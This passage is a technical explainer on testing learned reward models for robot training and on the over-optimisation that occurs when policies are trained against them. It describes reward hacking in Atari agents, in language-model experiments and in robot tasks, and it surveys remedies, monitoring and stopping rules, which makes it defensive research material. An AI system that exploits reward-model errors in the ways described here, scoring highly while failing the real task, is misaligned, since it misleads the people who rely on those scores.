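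The broadest evidence is RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues built alongside their survey. It has 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the failures are real. Annotators marked when the robot achieved or lost each part of the task, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including reward models built for robots and general-purpose vision-language models. Four suites of contrasting cases separate success from the signs that usually accompany it:

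- **Action and effect.** The robot makes the right movement without the result, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- **Constraints.** It handles an object well but chooses the wrong one, puts it in the wrong place or ignores the required order.
- **Persistence and reversal.** It achieves something and then loses it, for example by knocking over a shelf it has just filled.
- **Visibility.** The camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides the outcome.

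Some evaluators' final scores ranked whole episodes well enough for filtering. When Liang and colleagues kept the top tenth of episodes by final score, all of those selected using Robometer were fully complete, compared with 93 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward and 47 per cent for a random selection. Two other evaluators selected complete episodes no more often than chance.

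Moment-by-moment scores were much worse. Liang and colleagues compared observations one second apart and checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the task. Of 17,381 changes, only 1,702 were falls. The table includes the two kinds of model closest to those in robot training. Robo-ValueRL, whose targets are based on the remaining time and a penalty for failure, is the closest to a return-trained model. RynnValue predicts the seconds left until completion. The F1 score for falls is the harmonic mean of the two preceding columns, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls.

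| Evaluator | Share of falls it detected | Share of its predicted falls that were real | F1 for falls | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-ValueRL (return-type) | 53% | 11% | 0.175 | 0.416 |
| RynnValue-4B (time-based) | 51% | 15% | 0.235 | 0.509 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing pairs of images | 36% | 33% | 0.340 | 0.632 |
| Always predicting a rise | 0% | – | 0 | 0.474 |

The larger RynnValue-8B had almost the same F1 for falls, 0.236. Robo-ValueRL predicted a fall about half the time, whether the task was improving or getting worse, so its predictions of direction were close to chance. Xia and colleagues developed the model on two tasks, and the benchmark has many others on different robots. The result is therefore better evidence that a value model needs retesting whenever the task or the robot changes than that return-type targets fail in general.

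Evaluators that filtered well did not necessarily detect setbacks well. RoboReward had an F1 of 0.072 for detecting drops in task progress, because its five-point scale was too coarse to register most changes. On 131 episodes where progress reversed or the task ended incomplete, 17 of the 27 evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. The designer should therefore also run every test on a baseline that scores only by elapsed time, and distrust any measure on which that baseline does well.

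### When a correct prediction looks wrong

A model trained on returns can be correct and still disagree with a human judge. For example, if a robot's policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time while it is holding a cup and 90 per cent of the time after dropping it, the correct prediction falls by only 0.05 after a drop, because the robot usually recovers. A person judging how much of the task is done might lower their score from 60 per cent to 10 per cent.

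For this reason, when Liang and colleagues tested models of expected return, they checked only whether the predictions rose or fell, not by how much. Even the direction can be misleading, because dropping a badly gripped object can improve the robot's chances of success, as with the peg in the simulated insertion task.

To check whether the model is at fault, the designer collects held-out episodes in which the robot dropped a cup and compares the model's predictions after the drop with how often the robot went on to succeed. If it succeeded in 180 of 200 episodes, the observed rate is 0.90 with a standard error of about 0.02, and a prediction of 0.90 is right. If it succeeded in only 120, the same prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but people still think a drop should count more against the robot, the designer has to subtract a penalty for drops from the returns and retrain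 the model.

### Episodes from a newer policy

Held-out episodes come from the same policies as the training data, but the reward model will later score a policy that behaves differently. A useful check is to repeat the earlier tests on episodes from a newer policy, perhaps one trained by imitation or on another reward.

Some loss of calibration is expected, because the model predicts the returns of the policies that collected its data. A change in how it ranks attempts is more worrying. In one drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues pooled attempts from before and after training. The overall AUROC was still 0.813, but it was 0.372 for successes against wrong-drawer attempts, so Robometer usually scored the wrong-drawer attempts higher.

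They also devised a check that needs only episodes from the starting policy. Suppose training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. The best policy then produces an episode $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\hat r(\tau)$ is the episode's score. For example, suppose the robot can put the cup on the right shelf, put it on the wrong shelf or fail in some other way, and $\beta = 0.5$:

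| Outcome | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right shelf | 0.90 | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong shelf | 0.85 | 15% | 27% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 65% | 32% |

The right-shelf and wrong-shelf outcomes both become almost twice as common, even though the model ranks all three outcomes correctly. The designer should therefore compare the score of each type of failure with the scores of the episodes it could replace, not only with the score of a success.

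The task determines which episodes a failure can replace. In a stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer's scores would encourage wrong stacks in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine sets of training runs, and its predictions were correct for all nine.

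Testing the reward model on the starting policy's behaviour can assess only the failures that policy already produces, and someone has to sort those failures into types. Training a policy briefly on the reward model and then testing again can reveal behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

### Fresh human judgements

The earlier comparison between people's judgments and returns showed whether returns were an acceptable training target. To test the model, people rank new episodes, and the designer compares their rankings with both the model's scores and the actual returns. If people's rankings match the returns but not the model's scores, the model needs more data or better inputs. If the model's scores match the returns but people's rankings differ from both, the return omits something people value.

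The sample should include many of the newer policy's highest-scoring episodes, because training will make similar ones more common. Liang and colleagues cite work in which learned reward models scored robot behaviour too highly when it was unsafe or only superficially resembled the task, while human evaluators rejected it. Raters should not see the model's scores, which could influence their judgement.

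Finding no bad episodes in a small sample is only weak evidence that they are rare. If raters find nothing wrong in 50 randomly chosen high-scoring episodes, up to about 6 per cent of high-scoring episodes could still be bad, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 episodes, again with none found bad.

The designer should also keep difficult cases in the test set. Annotators checked every label in the RoboReward benchmark against the video, and Lee and colleagues discarded the examples that failed. This makes the labels more reliable but may remove borderline episodes, where a policy could score well without quite doing the task.

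### Matching the tests to the use

The same error does more damage in some uses than in others. Suppose one episode in a thousand is bad but gets the model's highest score. Filtering 10,000 episodes down to the top tenth lets in about ten bad ones, or 1 per cent of the selection. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates selects a bad one about 10 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 candidates this rises to about 63 per cent. A policy trained on the score can learn to produce bad episodes every time.

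Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be more faithful to the task when a decision puts more optimisation pressure on it. None of the evaluators they tested was faithful enough to provide dense reward.

| Use | Tests it requires | What the designer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering stored data | Held-out error; ranking of whole episodes; calibration if the cut-off is a fixed predicted return | Few failed episodes above the cut-off, including failures that resemble success |
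| Choosing among candidates | Ranking among candidates from the same start; episodes from the policy that produces the candidates; human judgement of the winners | Correct choices at the top of the ranking, checked at the number of candidates the system will use |
| Dense reward | All six tests, with a check of each failure type on the starting policy's episodes | Scores that fall after real losses, enough spread to learn from, and no bad outcome that outscores the episodes it could replace |

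## Training a policy against the model

The tests so far evaluate a reward model on existing episodes. Training a policy produces new episodes and makes the highest-scoring ones more common, whether or not their scores are accurate. Real results usually improve with the scores at first, then level off, and may eventually get worse while the scores keep rising. Over-optimisation means training past the point where real results start to fall.

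### How a policy finds the model's errors

1. The policy tries many slightly different behaviours, and the reward model scores them.
2. The training algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviours more common. Some of them are good, and the model overrates others.
3. The policy varies its new behaviour and tries again. Its episodes now resemble the stored experience less, so the model has fewer similar examples to go by and makes larger errors.
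4. Larger errors bring larger gains in score, so the next round of training favours them even more.

Selecting for high scores causes some disappointment even if the errors don't grow. Suppose the score $\hat x$ of an episode is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both have normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true quality of episodes with a given score:

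$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

If quality and error vary equally, only half of any rise in score reflects better quality, so an episode that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind waste effort but never make the policy worse. Quality can fall only if the errors follow another pattern, such as growing as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, in which strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

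In the cup example, the reward model might have learned that fast movement towards the shelf usually comes before success. A new policy can move faster than any operator did, and its score may keep rising even at speeds that make the cup bounce off the shelf.

### The model gap and the return gap

Let $h$ be the value that people would give an episode, $G$ its return and $\hat r$ the model's score, all on the same scale. The amount by which the model overrates the episode has two parts:

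$$\hat r - h = \underbrace{(\hat r - G)}_{\text{model gap}} + \underbrace{(G - h)}_{\text{return gap}}$$

When a cup bounces off the shelf, the return is 0. If the model predicts 0.9, the whole error is a model gap. When the robot drags a cup up the wall and onto the shelf, the return is 1, and if the model also predicts 1, there is no model gap. If people would give that attempt only 0.3 because of the scratched paint, the return gap is 0.7.

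More return data can narrow only the model gap. New episodes with bouncing cups would have returns of 0, so the model would learn to score them lower, but new episodes with dragged cups would have returns of 1 and would only reinforce the model's high scores. A more accurate model could even make the return gap more harmful by helping the policy find successful behaviour that people dislike.

The model gap can also appear when the model fit its original data correctly. If the operators nearly always recovered a dropped cup, the model correctly predicts a high return after a drop, but it will predict the same return for a new policy that can't pick the cup up again.

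### Early evidence from Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally collected new comparisons throughout training. In one variation, they collected all of them at the beginning, so the reward model was not trained on the agent's later behaviour. It captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised that part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program had made the comparisons from the game's own reward, so this failure came from a gap in the reward model, not from human taste.

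In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested fixed reward models more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games from demonstrations and comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons from the game score, supplying up to 6,800 labels during training. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

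Agents trained against a frozen, finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still learning, although a finished model should give better guidance. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The agents in these three games found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, scores sometimes dropped for a while, but the loopholes did not last because clips of the bad behaviour soon appeared among those sent for comparison and the annotator marked them down.

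The same experiments show a return gap in Montezuma's Revenge, where human annotators penalised the character's death but the game score does not. Agents trained on human comparisons scored clearly worse than agents trained on computed ones, partly because the game is very sensitive to labelling errors. The game score is the better choice for someone who wants points, and anyone who objects to the deaths should add a penalty for them to the score.

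### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of answers written by a language model, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

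They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning (PPO) changes the policy itself. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ with natural logarithms, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. The unit is the nat. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

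$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gain reaches 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 and falls back to 0 at a divergence of 25. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its formula probably fails when $d$ is very close to 0.

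Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they checked it at up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

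Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is not safe for the other. The gold model has the same role here as measured returns have for a return-trained model, so the curves show the model gap but not the gold model's disagreements with people.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) propose a rule for the highest gold score that a given amount of data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them off to get 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these.

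To test a proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, had the proxy choose the best of $N$ answers, and recorded the highest average gold score over all $N$. The table compares four formulas for how this peak score grows with the number of comparisons $M$, fitted to ten proxies of the smallest size. Each formula has two adjustable constants, and an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Peak gain grows in line with | $R^2$ |
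|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The first formula also fitted best for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise, with $R^2$ values of 0.989 and 0.972. With random errors in a third of the labels, its $R^2$ was still about 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest proxy, the experiment can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but under either formula each doubling of the data adds little.

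The formula comes from a simplified model of the problem, in which Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

- $\Delta$ is the average gain in gold reward over a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible answers.
- $K$ is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the starting policy that the designer allows, in nats.
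- $M$ is the number of comparisons.
- $p$ is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt, so it measures how far the data carries over.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, an inequality from information theory gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are candidates for the new prompt, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

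With $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 1$, the data term is $\log(600{,}001) \approx 13.3$, which allows a gain of about $5.16\sigma$. Doubling the data raises this by 2.6 per cent, to about $5.29\sigma$, and raises the largest useful KL budget by only 0.7 nats. Doubling the permitted gain would take more than $10^{22}$ comparisons.

These figures are upper limits. Choosing from 8,192 answers uses a KL budget of about 8, which caps the gain at $4\sigma$ however much data there is. If $p$ were 1, the data term would have stopped mattering beyond about 1,500 comparisons in the experiment, yet the measured peaks kept rising, so either $p$ was much smaller or the proxies fell well short of what their data allowed. The experiment therefore supports the slow growth in $M$ better than the constants. It also involved no human labels and no policy training. Besides best-of-$N$, Aouad and colleagues tested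 only a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the result of training with a KL penalty.

Aouad and colleagues derived the rule for comparisons, so applying it to returns is an inference. The argument about data carries over in part. If each of $M$ labels were the return of one episode, the labels would cover at most $M$ episodes, and the same steps would give $\log(1+pM)$, or about $5.02\sigma$ for 300,000 labels. But the proof assumes that rewards are normally distributed and unrelated to each other, while a robot's reward model relies on similar states having similar returns. The numbers also mean little for success labels, because if the starting policy succeeds half the time, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and even a perfect policy gains only $1\sigma$. Even so, collecting more of the same returns is probably a slow way to make hard optimisation safe.

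### Partial failures on robots

The main result can improve even when a policy over-optimises the reward model. In the drawer experiment of *CriticHack*, training on a frozen reward model raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so someone who tracked only successes would have seen an improvement. Training on the simulator's own measure did not produce the extra failures, so they came from the difference between the reward model and that measure.

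Liang and colleagues cite real-robot work by Tian and colleagues in which people rejected unsafe or superficial behaviour that learned reward models had scored too highly. A return-trained model could lead to such behaviour either because it mispredicts the return or because the return omits something people care about. If the model gave a high score to wiping movements that leave the table dirty, that would be a prediction error, since their return would be low. But a fast swing past someone's face that ends with the cup on the shelf would have a high return, so a high score would be an accurate prediction of the return even though the movement is unsafe.

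### Limiting how far the policy moves

The best-measured remedies come from language models, with another model as the judge. None of the experiments below used a return-trained reward model.

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$r_\beta(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the curves. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely, the answer loses about 0.69 in reward. On average, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the stored data, where low prediction error is a better guarantee of low regret.

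Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and for a given distance the penalty did not measurably improve it. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty did prevent collapse when Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on primary-school mathematics, with a small language model judging its answers (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 per cent with one. But when a program checked the answers of a smaller model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent, because it also limited useful changes.

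For a robot, the KL divergence adds up over an episode, so an average of 0.05 nats per step comes to 10 nats over 200 steps. It is also only a rough measure of risk, since a small, well-aimed change to the policy can greatly alter its behaviour. Even so, a KL limit has an advantage over the other methods in this comparison because it can also restrain the return gap. If the operators never dragged a cup up the wall, a policy that stays close to theirs will seldom do so.

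### Several reward models instead of one

Different reward models often make different mistakes outside their data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

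Suppose three models score a strange grasp 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and a clean one 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The strange grasp ranks higher by mean score (0.70 to 0.65), but the clean one ranks higher by lowest score (0.60 to 0.10) and under the uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ (0.65 to 0.61).

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising uncertainty prevented over-optimisation, but using the mean score did not when labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model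 needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

An ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its members share. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier work in which policies exploited misleading features that every member rewarded. Models trained on the same returns will all reward the dragged cup, and their agreement will make that reward look reliable.

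### Retraining on new episodes

The Atari experiments support updating the reward model as the policy changes. To update a return-trained model, the designer collects episodes from the current policy, measures their returns, adds them to the stored experience and retrains. This corrects the model's overrating of a behaviour soon after the policy finds it. It also replaces outdated predictions about recovery, because the new returns come from the current policy.

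The work needed to retrain the reward model depends on how the designer gets the returns. A program can label thousands of solutions to problems with known answers overnight. If a person has to decide whether each robot attempt succeeded, every round of retraining needs more of the labour that the model was meant to save. The episodes labelled for retraining should include both a random sample and the highest-scoring episodes, where behaviour that the model overrates is concentrated.

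Retraining does not narrow the return gap, because the new returns omit the same things as the old ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues warns that a policy and its evaluator, when trained in turn, can converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. A model retrained ten times on success labels may be excellent at recognising success and still give the top score to every successful attempt that scratches a wall.

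### Changing how the policy learns from the scores

Two recent methods leave the reward model alone. Gradient regularisation rests on the idea that an exploited error is often a narrow peak, where a small change in behaviour would lose most of the score. Ackermann and colleagues therefore steer training towards broad peaks by maximising

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average learned reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters. In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient twice, the second time at slightly shifted parameters. In one set of experiments this took each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

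The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers on AlpacaFarm, which tests instruction following. It also gives the accuracy in the mathematics experiment with a language-model judge. Reference resets keep the KL penalty but regularly replace $\pi_0$ with the current policy.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B policy | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
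|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation had the best result in every column, without any KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could lead a policy to a peak that is broad but wrong. The dragged cup is probably such a case, because it can be dragged in hundreds of slightly different ways that all end in success. The method's theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which suits robot control better than language, but the experiments covered only language models.

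The other method looks at each answer's advantage, which here means its score minus the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign for answer $j$:

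$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

$A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the list of numbers that the last layer receives for the answer, and $\bar h$ is the average of these lists over the group. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets how much error to allow for. Suppose $A_j = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the distance between $h_j$ and $\bar h$ is 2, $\Delta_j$ is 0.1 and the weight is 0.5, so the answer counts half as much as usual. If the distance is 8, $\Delta_j$ is 0.025 and the weight is −1, so training makes the answer less likely despite its high score.

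Ono and colleagues compared this method with standard training and with an ensemble of three smaller reward models that used the uncertainty penalty. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to one written by a person.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
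| Standard training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Advantage-sign weighting | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The weighting helped most where the reward model was weakest. On summaries by the Qwen model, it did no better than standard training, while a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3 per cent. On summaries by the Pythia model, the weighted policy also finished with a higher gold score than standard training ever reached, so stopping the standard run at its peak would not have matched it. The ensemble's poor results are hard to reconcile with those of Coste and colleagues. The small size of its reward models doesn't seem to be the reason, because larger ones did not improve its results on the Pythia summaries.

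Ono and colleagues found that their method still needs a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed when they set $\beta$ to 0.001. The method also ignores errors in the size of an advantage when its sign is right. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's evaluations to choose the settings for every method, and a designer can do the same only with a trustworthy measure to tune on. On a robot, the method would need groups of attempts from the same starting position, which are easy to arrange in a simulator but laborious in a laboratory.

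A designer using a reward model trained on returns might reasonably start with a KL limit and regular retraining, since both are simple and retraining corrects the model itself. An ensemble is worth adding if the reward model takes little compute to train. Bounding the model's output, for instance with Preference As Reward, can delay the decline further.

### Monitoring the training run

Even with these remedies, the designer should measure real results during training by saving the policy at regular intervals and running a fixed number of new episodes with each saved copy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In that case, checks at equal intervals are about evenly spaced along their curves, which plot reward against the square root of the KL divergence.

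The **held-out gold measure** for a return-trained model is the return of the new episodes, measured independently of the model. For the cup, it could be a person's check or a pressure sensor on the shelf. The measure stays held out only if these episodes are kept out of retraining and aren't used both to choose the training settings and to report the final result. If 20 saved policies all truly succeed 80 per cent of the time and the designer tests each on 100 episodes, the best will appear to succeed about 87 per cent of the time, so the chosen policy needs a fresh test.

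In periodic human audits, people watch a random sample of episodes without seeing scores or returns, and mark whether they would accept the behaviour. Watching 100 episodes of 20 seconds takes about 33 minutes. They should also watch some of the highest-scoring episodes, where exploits are likely to appear first, but only the random sample should count towards the approval rate.

**A stopping rule.** The designer should write the rule down before training, when a rising score can't yet influence the decision. One possible rule is to stop when success or approval falls below its best earlier value by more than two standard errors of the difference at two checks in a row. A single dangerous episode should stop the run at once. Suppose the checks on the cup robot, with 100 random episodes each, give these invented results:

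| Check | Model's average score | Measured success | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 58% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 77% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 64% | 45% |

At check 4, approval is 16 points below its best, and at check 5 it is 23 points below. The standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so the rule stops the run after check 5. A rule based on success alone would let the run continue, because only one check so far would count as bad. The model's score shows no sign of a problem.

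The columns also help locate the fault. From check 2 to check 4, measured success stays close to the model's score but approval drops well below success, which points to a return gap. At check 5, the model's score is far above measured success, so a large model gap has opened as well. A growing gradient or growing disagreement within an ensemble can prompt an earlier check. Ackermann and colleagues saw the size of the gradient increase as their policy began to exploit its judge, though they warn that this signal could mislead if the policy has settled on a broad but wrong peak.

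After stopping training, the designer watches the successful episodes that people rejected. If they show the robot dragging cups up the wall, the designer adds a penalty for that to the returns and retrains the model. The same retraining should include the episodes from check 5 that scored high but failed, once the designer has replaced them in the held-out measure. Training can then resume from the policy saved at check 2 or 3, whichever does better on fresh episodes.
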